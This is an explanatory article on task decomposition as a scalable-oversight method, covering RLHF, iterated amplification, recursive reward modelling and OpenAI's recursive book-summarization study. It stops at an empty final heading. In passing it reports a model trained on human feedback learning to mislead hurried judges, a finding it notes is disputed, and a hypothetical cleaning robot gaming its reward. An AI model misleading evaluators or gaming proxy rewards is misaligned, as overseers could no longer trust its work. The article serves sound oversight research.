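# Task decomposition for scalable oversight: why small subtasks can be easier to check than whole outputs

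## The problem of judging long or expert outputs, and what it means to split a task

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller subtasks whose answers help someone do or judge the whole. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, it is one approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. For example, a reader who cannot tell whether a two-hundred-page report is sound may still be able to tell whether one paragraph matches the study it cites. If enough of the report can be split into questions of that size, checking them can partly substitute for judging the whole report directly, which nobody can do.

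Developers train language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, partly by asking people which outputs are good. This method works only as well as those people can judge the outputs.

### How human judgments train a model

A learning system needs a training signal, a measure that ranks one behaviour above another. In Go, the rules provide it. For most useful work, no program can compute the signal, so people provide it by demonstrating the task or rating what the system did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour in video games and simulated robots. Feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with their environment was enough to train them.

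Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became the standard recipe for language models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labellers. They began by writing demonstrations, examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3, the company's large model of the time, to imitate them; this stage used about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model: a model that predicts how people would rate an output. A reward model gives each output *A* a single number *r(A)*. In the usual form, training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two of them matches the odds that a person prefers one output to the other:

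log( p / (1 − p) ) = r(A) − r(B)

Here *p* is the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B*. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88% of judgments should favour *A*.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

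The recipe saves human effort because, after people have judged some thousands of answers, the reward model can score any number more. It also makes all later training depend on those initial judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the learned reward at best a proxy and warns that training can push it past the point where higher scores mean better answers. The November 2026 version of the book also describes human feedback as only one part of a model's later training, alongside a newer method that takes its reward from domains with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. That method spares people from judging mathematical answers, but it doesn't help them judge a policy report.

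### When nobody can give the judgment

Some outputs take too long to judge, and some need knowledge that few people have. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of both, a summary of an entire sub-field of science, which a person could not write or grade without a great deal of time and expertise. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and names economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. The paper also notes that waiting for results can be too slow, since someone who wants to learn from the long-term health of public transit systems waits ten years for each new data point.

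Human judgment can fail even on much easier material. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, one of the five participants scored 89%, against 49% for the other four. On exam questions from many specialist subjects, with a different group of five, the scores were 84% and 57%. The numbers are rough because the groups were small and there were only 100 questions each, but in both cases the typical participant's answers would have made poor training labels.

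Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had three minutes to read a long passage and judge a model's argument for one of two possible answers to a question about it. Before any reinforcement learning, they judged wrongly 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After it, their error rate rose to between 48 and 59%, and Wen and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had made the model better at misleading people. That conclusion is in doubt, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model never saw the passage, and that the language model saw so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in the text it received. When they repaired one version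 of the set-up and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The error rate from before training is the useful one here, because it shows how badly hurried readers judge even with the full text in front of them.

Adding more raters does not necessarily help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and a majority vote won't correct a mistake that most of them share.

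Replacing a hard judgment with an easier one can reward the wrong behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office that would satisfy someone who inspected it for several hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. If the designers check only whether any dirt is visible, a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug scores as well as one that cleans. If they notice that robots which clean well also use a lot of bleach, and so reward bleach consumption, the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was linked to cleanliness among robots that were trying to clean, but training searches over all behaviours, including those for which the link breaks. Goodhart's law is the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes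 a target.

Some measures of written work are easy to check but miss part of its quality. For a summary of a scientific field, Wu and colleagues mention counting how often the words relate to the topic, or checking whether each sentence is accurate. A summary could pass both tests and still leave out the main dispute in the field.

Amodei and colleagues introduced the term scalable oversight for this situation. In their account, the designer can evaluate the system correctly, for example by asking a person, but lacks the resources to do so often. The problem is to get good behaviour from only a few evaluations. Bowman and colleagues moved the emphasis to "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant" to the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a leading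 AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

In the 2016 definition the overseer lacks time, and in the 2022 definition the overseer lacks ability. Task decomposition is meant to help with both, but it helps more reliably with lack of time. Splitting a long text gives the overseer shorter texts to read, but splitting a question that needs a chemist may well produce smaller questions that each still need a chemist.

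### Decompose and respond

Wu and colleagues put two conditions on a useful subtask. It must be simpler than the task it came from, and having its answer must help a person demonstrate or evaluate that larger task. A system that works this way then needs only two operations:

- **Decompose:** given a task, ask for answers to a set of simpler tasks.
- **Respond:** given a task and the answers to some simpler ones, or to none, answer the task.

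Their example is the assignment "Write a research report on climate change interventions". One subtask might be to list the most promising interventions. That is still a large request, so it is split further into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste, or how nations can coordinate when each would rather leave the effort to the others. Splitting continues until each question is small enough for a person to answer it or judge an answer to it. A person or model then answers the small questions. Those answers go into the list of interventions, and the list goes into the report.

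This can be drawn as a task tree, with the whole task at the top (the root) and the smallest subtasks at the bottom (the leaves). Each subtask is a node, and the output of any node below the root is an intermediate result. A node whose input consists of the results below it is a composition task. For example, whoever compiles the list of interventions works from the answers about food waste and the rest, and may never open the studies behind them. A task tree also lets a person handle material too long to read. Christiano and colleagues describe a person answering a question about the main risks in a hundred-page design document, who looks at small parts of the document as needed and passes on questions that depend on smaller and smaller parts of it.

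### Splitting the work, splitting the judgment, and checking a sample

Discussions of task decomposition often run together three practices that can occur separately.

One is splitting the work among different people, or different copies of a model, who answer the questions in the tree. Their answers form the basis of the report. Each intermediate result is recorded separately with the input that produced it, so a reviewer can make a local check, which means judging one result against its own node's input. To check the answer on food waste, for example, the reviewer compares it with the studies used to produce it and ignores the rest of the report.

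A task can also be split after the work is finished, by dividing up the evaluation. A single model may have written the climate report in one go, by a process nobody can follow. The reviewer can have one assistant recalculate the figures, another compare the citations with their sources, and a third look for interventions that the report should have covered. Each assistant checks one aspect of quality, which may concern the whole text, and there is no record of how the model based one claim on another.

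Checking only some outputs doesn't require splitting a task. Amodei and colleagues proposed a form of training in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although its performance on every attempt counts. They suggested first trying this with the reward revealed on a random 10% of attempts, and also described a variant in which the system requests the rewards it would learn most from. This reduces the number of attempts that must be judged, but each attempt stays whole and is as hard to judge as before.

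A task tree lends itself to combining local checks with sampling, because checking every node can take a long time even when each check is easy. Suppose that every task splits into ten, three times over, giving a tree of 1,111 nodes. At five minutes per local check, checking all of them takes about 93 hours, which may be longer than reading the report and its sources would have taken. An audit is a local check of a node selected from many, with the rest left unchecked, and the audit rate is the share of nodes that reviewers check in this way. At an audit rate of 5%, the same tree takes less than five hours, but 95% of its nodes go unchecked.

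### Where the idea came from

Two proposals from 2018 established task decomposition as an approach in AI safety. Iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, splits the work of answering a question. A person receives a question that is slightly too hard, breaks it into subquestions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model and harder questions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits the work of judging an output. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user first trains assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and then rates each novel with their help.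 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both methods as dividing hard evaluation problems into simpler ones, which fits recursive reward modelling better than amplification. Both methods assume that people can judge small pieces and see how the pieces fit together. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states this assumption for amplification, saying that a person facing part of a task can name the smaller components that make it up, and can do very small instances of the task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

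The first experiments did not test that assumption. Christiano and colleagues used five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. Amplification learned all five with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that a model can learn from decompositions alone, without anyone supplying the right answer to the full question. The paper states outright that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. To support the idea that they can, it points to human organizations, which often outperform any of their members.

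*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, raises two doubts about splitting tasks. Some tasks consist of steps that must be done in order, and in a 1999 online chess match, Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs working together. Christiano and colleagues had already answered the first doubt by arguing that copies of the model can work one after another, and that the team need only be slightly better than a single copy for the model to learn from it. The chess match is harder to dismiss because it suggests that a strong player's sense of the whole position may be impossible to break into pieces.

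Leike and colleagues raise two further worries about their proposal. The list of aspects to evaluate has to be exhaustive, because training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. Small errors by the assistants might also grow into larger ones in the model those assistants help to train, a question the researchers leave open. In 2021, Wu and colleagues still considered it unknown how far natural tasks can be split. They tried the idea with human judges on summarizing whole novels, a task that is easier to divide than most.

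## How a model learned to summarize books from judgments of short passages

A novel suits task decomposition because a simple program can split it, so Wu and colleagues did not need to teach a model how to break up the task. The model summarized any text that was short enough. A fixed rule cut longer text into pieces, and the procedure started again on each piece. Every node in the resulting task tree is the same kind of job, so a single model could learn all of them. The researchers first tried separate models for different levels of the tree, but one model for all levels worked better.

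### From 200 passages to one summary

The models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could take in 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or about 1,500 English words. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so the program cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter boundaries or blank lines where possible. The model summarized each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This left about 20 summaries, which the program joined in groups of up to eight for the model to summarize again. One more round usually produced a summary of the whole book.

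| Level of the tree | What the model summarizes | Nodes in an average book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| First composition level | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second composition level | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| Root | The summaries that remain | 1 | 384 tokens |

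The summary of a whole novel has fewer than 300 words, so the model has to leave out almost everything that happens in the book as it combines summaries of short passages into a summary of the whole.

A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow by itself, for example because it may call the heroine "she" throughout. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the model "previous context", which consisted of as many earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree as would fit, in order. A model summarizing pages 5 and 6 got the text of those pages plus the latest part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The researchers also tried supplying the preceding pages themselves, but this worked less well because the model had too little room to make use of them. Previous context covers only earlier parts of the book, so the input includes nothing from later chapters.

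### Which nodes people judged, and what they saw

The input for a leaf node was a passage of the book. For a composition task, the best model available first wrote all the summaries below it, because paying people to write them would have cost too much. A labeller then either wrote a summary of the input or compared summaries that the model had written. The researchers used these labels to train the model in the standard way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

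The researchers changed which nodes people labelled as the project went on. At first people labelled only the opening passages of each book, because the inputs to higher nodes are useless until the summaries below them are plausible. Once the passage summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the first composition task. Later they sampled from the whole tree by picking a random depth and then a random node at that depth. If all four depths are equally likely, this method picks the root in a quarter of draws and any particular leaf in about one draw out of 800. People therefore label summaries of summaries far more often than they would if every node were equally likely to be drawn.

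In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of behaviour that a reward applies to. Wu and colleagues made each node its own episode. The model writes one summary, and the reward model scores it against that node's input, with no part of the score passing to other nodes. If the summary of a passage leaves out a letter that explains the plot thirty chapters later, the book summary suffers, but that later harm doesn't lower the reward for the passage summary. The researchers chose this arrangement because their labels were also about single nodes, so each reward corresponded to a judgment that a person could make.

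Labellers mainly judged whether a summary included what was important and nothing trivial (coverage), whether it was faithful to the text (accuracy), and whether a reader could follow it (coherence). Higher in the tree, they also considered whether it described larger developments instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, asking, for example, how well a 100-token summary used its 100 tokens, so that the model could not earn better ratings just by writing more.

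The text in question was always the node's direct input. At a composition task, an accurate summary was one that agreed with the summaries below it, whether or not those were true of the book. Labellers did not go back to the book to find out. (They did often work through the opening passages in sequence, and so knew a little more of the story than the model did.)

Wu and colleagues would have preferred a design in which the labeller at every level judges a summary of the whole stretch of the book that it covers, with the model's lower-level summaries serving only as an aid. A labeller who found that two of those summaries contradicted each other could check the book. At the root, the reward model would then predict how well the summary represents the book, which is what the researchers wanted to know. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors from one level to the next.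 But their models could not take in enough text, and the design would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work somewhat harder, so they started with the simpler version and left the other for later.

### What the labels cost

A labeller needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, four minutes to write a summary of it, and a minute and a half to compare two summaries. Labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage pair by pair, which spread the reading time over several comparisons and brought the measured time down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Across the tree, writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

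Adding comparisons to the training data also made better use of people's time. On the opening passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary.

People took over 12 hours on average to read an entire book and over an hour more to summarize it, which is more than 50 times as long as a single decomposed task took. In the time required for 100,000 node labels, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

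This compares the effort needed to collect two kinds of label, but not how useful each kind is. One judgment of a book summary by someone who knows the book contains information that no number of judgments of single passages can supply. The difference in effort would also shrink if each reader wrote several summaries of the same book, though the researchers found it hard to get people to write ones that differed much. Judging passages takes less effort only if people label some of the nodes in each book's tree rather than all of them, since a full tree has more than 200.

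### Ratings from people who had read the books

Good marks on single nodes don't prove that the final summaries are good, so for the test Wu and colleagues paid people to read whole books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, all too new to have been in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The two labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better. At 12 hours a book, the reading alone must have taken more than 900 hours.

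Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). The model's summaries were far worse on average. The largest model did significantly better with reinforcement learning than with imitation alone.

*In an Instant* by Suzanne Redfearn, one of the test books, is narrated by Finn, who dies in a crash and watches her family and her friend Mo cope without her. In one low-rated summary, which scored 2, Mo dies in the crash but is at a wedding a few sentences later, and Finn is never mentioned. The first problem labellers reported was confusion between characters. They also complained that summaries missed the essence of a book, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Even the better summaries often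 read as a list of events. Non-fiction did better than novels, with all six non-fiction books among the 40 ranking in the top 11 by average rating.

The book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single kind of node. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, since mistakes from every level end up in the final text. Averaging the scores from local checks therefore overestimates the quality of the whole summary, and only people who had read the books could measure by how much.

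### Training on the first few pages

Paul Christiano, who managed the team together with Jan Leike, has explained what he considers the main point of the project for AI safety. The amount of human data needed does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. The logarithm comes from the shape of the tree. If a book has *N* tokens, each passage has *L* tokens, and each composition task joins *b* summaries, then the number of composition levels is about

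log(N / L) / log(b), rounded up.

For 200 passages joined ten at a time, this gives 2.3, which rounds up to three levels. A text ten times as long gives 3.3, which rounds up to four. If people have to label examples from every level, the longer text adds only one level to their work. If the model can apply what it learned at the lower levels to the higher ones, they may not need to do any extra work.

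The experiment offers some support for the more optimistic possibility. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model only on the first subtree, which is a book's first composition task and the 10 to 13 passages below it, or roughly the opening twentieth of the text. It was never trained on later chapters or on either of the top two levels of the tree, yet it summarized whole books about as well as the versions trained on the full tree. On BookSum, a separate collection of book summaries, it did slightly better than those versions on one automatic measure of similarity to the human-written text and slightly worse on another.

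The same result was a disappointment in another way. Labels from the upper levels come closest to the real task, and adding them brought no clear improvement. The last of the large models to train on the full tree was even noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- They did little tuning of the largest models' training settings, because each run cost so much computation.
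- The inputs get worse towards the top of the tree. Labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they had to work from were incoherent, so the training signal from those levels was noisier.
- Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaves, whereas leaves make up the vast majority of the work in summarizing an actual book. The best full-tree model had in fact become worse at the lower levels and better at the higher ones.

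None of these explains the last model's decline very well. It got lower ratings at every level, which is evidence against the idea that it had improved at one level at the expense of another. The researchers could not rule out a bug or bad luck in that training run.

In any system of this kind, changing the model also changes the summaries it writes, which are the inputs to its own composition tasks. The model therefore keeps receiving inputs unlike the ones it trained on, and the mismatch grows at higher levels. This may partly explain why training on passages, the lowest level, helped so much. Wu and colleagues noticed that extra training there generally improved the ratings one level up.

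I would be wrong to read the first-subtree result as proof that human judgment at the top is unnecessary.

The upper levels may have added little only because the labels there were poor. Christiano expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books would, but nobody could test this with a model limited to 2,048 tokens. He believed good summaries need a more flexible way of splitting the task. For example, if an unfamiliar character appears in chapter 2, the model should be able to ask who it is and get an answer from a copy that has read chapter 1. He thought the team should probably have started with this kind of decomposition.

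### Book summaries now that a model can read the whole book

The limit that shaped this design has since disappeared. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which documents a model from September 2026, lists a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, or about 555,000 words. That is nearly 500 times as large as the window Wu and colleagues had, and large enough to fit *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has close to half a million words.

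Developers still split long texts, partly because some models have smaller context windows. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for testing book summaries, merges summaries in the same way for books that don't fit, and also uses a method that updates one running summary as the model moves through the text. But splitting can also help when the text does fit. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model write code to search a long input, split it and call itself on the pieces. On four tasks with long inputs, this worked better than giving the same model the whole input at once, even for shorter inputs. The model chooses how to split the input, which is closer to what Christiano wanted than splitting by a fixed rule.

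*SPD-RAG* (2026) cites Ou and Lapata's finding that merging summaries level by level can also amplify false statements. Their paper, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), tests ways of bringing the source text back in at the higher levels, such as replacing intermediate summaries with the relevant passages. This gives the model much the same access to the source that Wu and colleagues would have liked to give their labellers.

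The best models now cover a novel about as thoroughly as people do. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels, which averaged 147,000 tokens, with summaries of the same books by nine models. Another model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The human summaries skipped 22% of chapters, GPT-5.4 skipped 17%, and several small models skipped over 40%. Most models put more weight on endings than people did, and this tendency was stronger when they had the full text. The 2021 model had put more weight on the earlier parts of a book. The matching was imperfect, and it measures which chapters a summary mentions, not whether it describes them accurately.

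A model may know the plot of an old and famous book without reading it, which makes such books an awkward test. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked two models from 2025 to summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The summary from the full text was usually more complete, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, some combinations of models judged the one from memory better. Models did most of the judging and looked at completeness, so invented details could have helped a summary.

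People still seem to write better summaries than models do. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The source texts ranged from Chinese web novels to EU laws. Raters preferred the human summary in 66 to 90% of pairings, depending on the model. Human summaries did better on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on coherence. These figures pool several kinds of document, only one of which is fiction, and the models are older than Claude Fable 5.1, so the gap for novels may be smaller now.

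The change in coherence makes errors harder for a human checker to notice. In 2021, any reader could see that a summary was bad if it became incoherent after three sentences. When a fluent summary gives a wrong motive or omits a subplot, a checker can find the error only by comparing the summary with the book.

### The checker still has not read the book

A larger context window doesn't reduce the 12 hours a person needs to read a novel. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, calls it infeasible to have people read long books to check summaries of them. The researchers instead hired people who had already read a recent book for their own reasons. They broke 130 summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims and had these readers judge each one, at a total cost of $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. This works well for a study, but it depends on finding people who have already read the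 text, which isn't possible for a report that a model has just written.

A model that summarizes a book in one pass also produces no task tree, so a person who doubts a statement in the summary can't trace it down to the passage it came from. People can still split the work of judging the summary, for example by checking individual claims, as in *FABLES*. Some claims are easy to look up, but others, such as that a character never forgives her brother, concern the whole book.

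The design that Wu and colleagues preferred has since become practical. A current model can fit an entire novel in its context, answer a labeller's questions about it and point to the relevant pages for the labeller to read. The labeller could then judge a summary against the book itself without reading all of it.

What the checker is asked to judge also makes a difference.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five models judge every sentence separately and compared the results with the human labels. The average of the sentence scores matched the labels better than the strict rule did for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.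 People apparently let a summary pass when most of it was right. The researchers also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 of them as errors. These summaries were mostly only a few sentences long, and a mistake is easier to miss in a longer one because more correct sentences surround it. Asking people to judge each sentence seems safer than asking them to judge the whole summary.

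Even then, people miss errors. *STORYSUMM* (2024) collected summaries of 96 short stories with labels for each sentence. One story reveals at the end that the protagonist is luring a woman to her death to eat her heart. The summary got this wrong, and annotators who worked through it in detail did not notice, although the mistake is obvious once pointed out. The study recommends using several kinds of annotators and procedures, because each finds errors that the others miss.

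## What makes a small subtask easier to judge

Checking the summary of one passage is easier than checking the summary of a book, for several reasons that usually occur together. The checker has less to read and a narrower question to answer. The work may require less skill, and mistakes are easier to locate. If a system has summarized the parts, those summaries can also help a person judge the whole. But having less to read at once saves no time overall if someone has to check every part.

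### What it costs to check everything

In the book project, labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. The table applies these times to an average book with 200 passages and 24 composition tasks. It assumes, generously, that a composition task takes no longer than a passage.

| Job | Time for one person |
|---|---|
| Check one passage | 4 minutes |
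| Check all 200 passages | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Check all 224 nodes | About 15 hours |
| Check 11 nodes (about 5%) | 44 minutes |
| Read the whole book | Over 12 hours |

Checking all the passages takes about as long as reading the book, because the passages are the book. The same holds for any task tree that covers all of its source material. Suppose the tree has *N* nodes, and a checker needs on average *r* minutes to read a node's input and *j* minutes to judge its output. Checking every node then takes

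N × (r + j) = Nr + Nj minutes.

The term *Nr* is at least the time needed to read all the material once, and cutting the material into smaller pieces doesn't reduce it. *Nj* grows with the number of pieces. If people check only a share *a* of the nodes (the audit rate), the total time falls to *a* × *N* × (*r* + *j*), so the time saved comes from auditing only some of the nodes.

The thirteen-hour estimate is probably too low, because Wu and colleagues timed their labellers on the opening passages of books, where there is little earlier story to catch up on. A passage from the middle of a book comes with summaries of what happened before, which can run to about 1,300 tokens, twice the length of the passage itself. Whenever the pieces of a text depend on one another, the checker has to learn the background again for each piece, while someone who reads straight through learns it once. After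 spending 12 hours reading a novel, a person can also judge ten different summaries of it in little extra time.

Splitting a task changes how people can organize the checking. No one person has to set aside 12 hours to read a novel before judging a summary of its plot, and 200 people could check one passage each and finish within minutes. A checker who stops after 11 subtasks still has 11 finished judgments, whereas someone who stops a third of the way through the novel can't say much about the summary. Sampling depends on having these separate judgments, although whether 11 are enough is a matter of probability.

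A person can also read less by checking the upper levels of the tree. The 200 passage summaries of an average book contain at most about 25,600 tokens, or some 19,000 words, while the book has more than 100,000 words. A person could check all 20 nodes at the first composition level in under three hours, even if each node took twice as long, and so follow the story from beginning to end. But they would be assuming that the passage summaries are accurate, as the labellers did when they judged composition tasks.

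### A narrower question gets steadier answers

Rating the faithfulness of a story summary from 1 to 100 involves finding the mistakes, deciding how serious each one is and turning those judgments into a number. Two people who notice the same mistakes may still give different ratings. They have much less room to disagree when asked only whether the story supports one clause of the summary.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, measured how much this matters. In 44 earlier papers in which people had evaluated long summaries, they found that 37 asked for a judgment of the whole summary and only 6 asked about smaller units. They then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, each a little over 200 words long. Some were of science-fiction stories from the SQuALITY collection, with about 5,200 words per story, and the others were of biomedical articles from PubMed, with about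 3,100 words per article. Three people rated each summary as a whole. Three people also went through it clause by clause and marked each clause as faithful to the source or not, which gives the score

F = (clauses marked faithful) / (all clauses).

Annotators agreed more closely when they judged individual clauses than when they rated whole summaries. On the story summaries, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8, and on the article summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. The drop was smaller, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the researchers stopped the summarizing models from copying phrases out of the articles, presumably because a clause in new words takes more interpretation and so leaves more room for disagreement.

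The large drop for stories needs some caution because the ratings of whole outputs came from an earlier study with different annotators. For the articles, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment, so the smaller difference there is safer to rely on.

Part of the drop is also plain arithmetic. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and each annotator misjudges any given clause 10% of the time, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the resulting score is

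√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points, even though every annotator makes about two mistakes per summary. The mistakes partly cancel out. This is a real benefit of asking many small questions, but it only works on mistakes that annotators make independently. If a clause fools everyone in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the spread will look excellent.

Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order. But the clause score treats all clauses as equally important. A summary of a detective story that gets 19 clauses right and names the wrong murderer in the twentieth scores 95%. The score also measures only faithfulness, so a summary that leaves out the murder can score 100%.

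Krishna and colleagues then tried a form of sampling in which each annotator's score came from a random half of the clauses. They compared the resulting ranking of summaries with the ranking from all the clauses, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With half the clauses, τ was between 0.78 and 0.89, so roughly 89 to 94% of pairs of summaries kept their order. The spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the scores for articles varied more than whole ratings did. The researchers also warn that a partial check may work less well on summaries with very few errors. The summaries in the study had many errors, so a random half of the clauses will usually contain some.

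Judging half the clauses did not halve the work, because annotators still had to know the source. In a separate test, the median time per clause was 41 seconds overall but 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary, when annotators were still learning the text. The researchers tried to reduce this effort by highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. When they picked the sentences by hand, the first five clauses took only 60 seconds each, but accuracy did not improve. Annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them. Most said they still needed to read the entire document, because a highlighted sentence often left out something essential, such as which character "he" was.

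A narrow question and a short input are therefore separate advantages. These annotators had a narrow question about a long text, while the labellers in the book project had a short text but had to judge which of two summaries was better overall, which is a fairly broad question. A local check can have both advantages if the subtask has a short input of its own and the checker knows exactly what to look for in the output.

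### Finding the faulty piece

No one can tell from a rating of 60 out of 100 what needs fixing. In a task tree, a person who doubts a statement in the book summary can follow it down one level at a time to the passage it came from. This takes four short readings instead of a search through 200 passages. Wu and colleagues describe this as a way to trace "a relatively isolated fact". But a remark that a marriage slowly fell apart draws on many passages, so following it down the tree leads to many places.

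The value of locating errors is easier to measure in computer programs, because tests show whether a repair worked. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took 30 competition problems for which GPT-4 had written a faulty program. A model reorganized each program into smaller functions and described the subtask each function was meant to perform. The reorganized program had to give the same test outputs as the original, so the bugs remained. Thirty programmers, 11 of them experts, then tried to repair the programs in their original or reorganized form.

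Non-experts took 40 minutes to get the original programs to pass 68% of the tests on average, but only 12 minutes with the reorganized programs. They fully repaired 63% of the reorganized programs, up from 30% of the originals and slightly more than the 57% that experts repaired without help. The experts improved too, to 90%. Nearly all of the benefit came on hard problems, which took non-experts more than 40 minutes. Splitting the program made little difference on problems that took them less than 25 minutes.

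In two examples, splitting a program into functions made its structure visible, and people found the error by looking at how the functions fitted together as well as inside them. The first program had to treat certain special cases differently from the rest. After the model had put two of these cases into their own functions, people quickly noticed that a third was missing. The second program opened and closed a row of doors, and its functions handled each door separately. Anyone who had read the problem knew that the doors affected one another, so the function names were enough to reveal the mistake.

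The benefit depended on where the model made the cuts. A fixed rule that turned every loop and every "if" statement into a separate function helped less. So did a model that had only seen examples written by the researchers. The best version learned from records of earlier repairs, in which Wen and colleagues had measured the "assistive value" of each way of splitting a program:

η = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

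Here *q(t)* is the share of tests the program passes after someone has worked on it for *t* minutes, and *T* is the time allowed. A split scores well if people improve the program quickly. When people compared two splits without doing the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples from earlier repairs, picked correctly 78% of the time. People who design task trees should therefore be wary of their intuition about which pieces will be easy to check, and measure how well people do with them.

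Unlike most checkers, programmers can run the program and see what happens. The non-experts were also competent programmers who could solve medium-difficulty problems by themselves. The study did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation. A failed test gives programmers a reason to keep looking, which readers of a well-written report with one false premise don't have.

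### Checking work that the checker could not do

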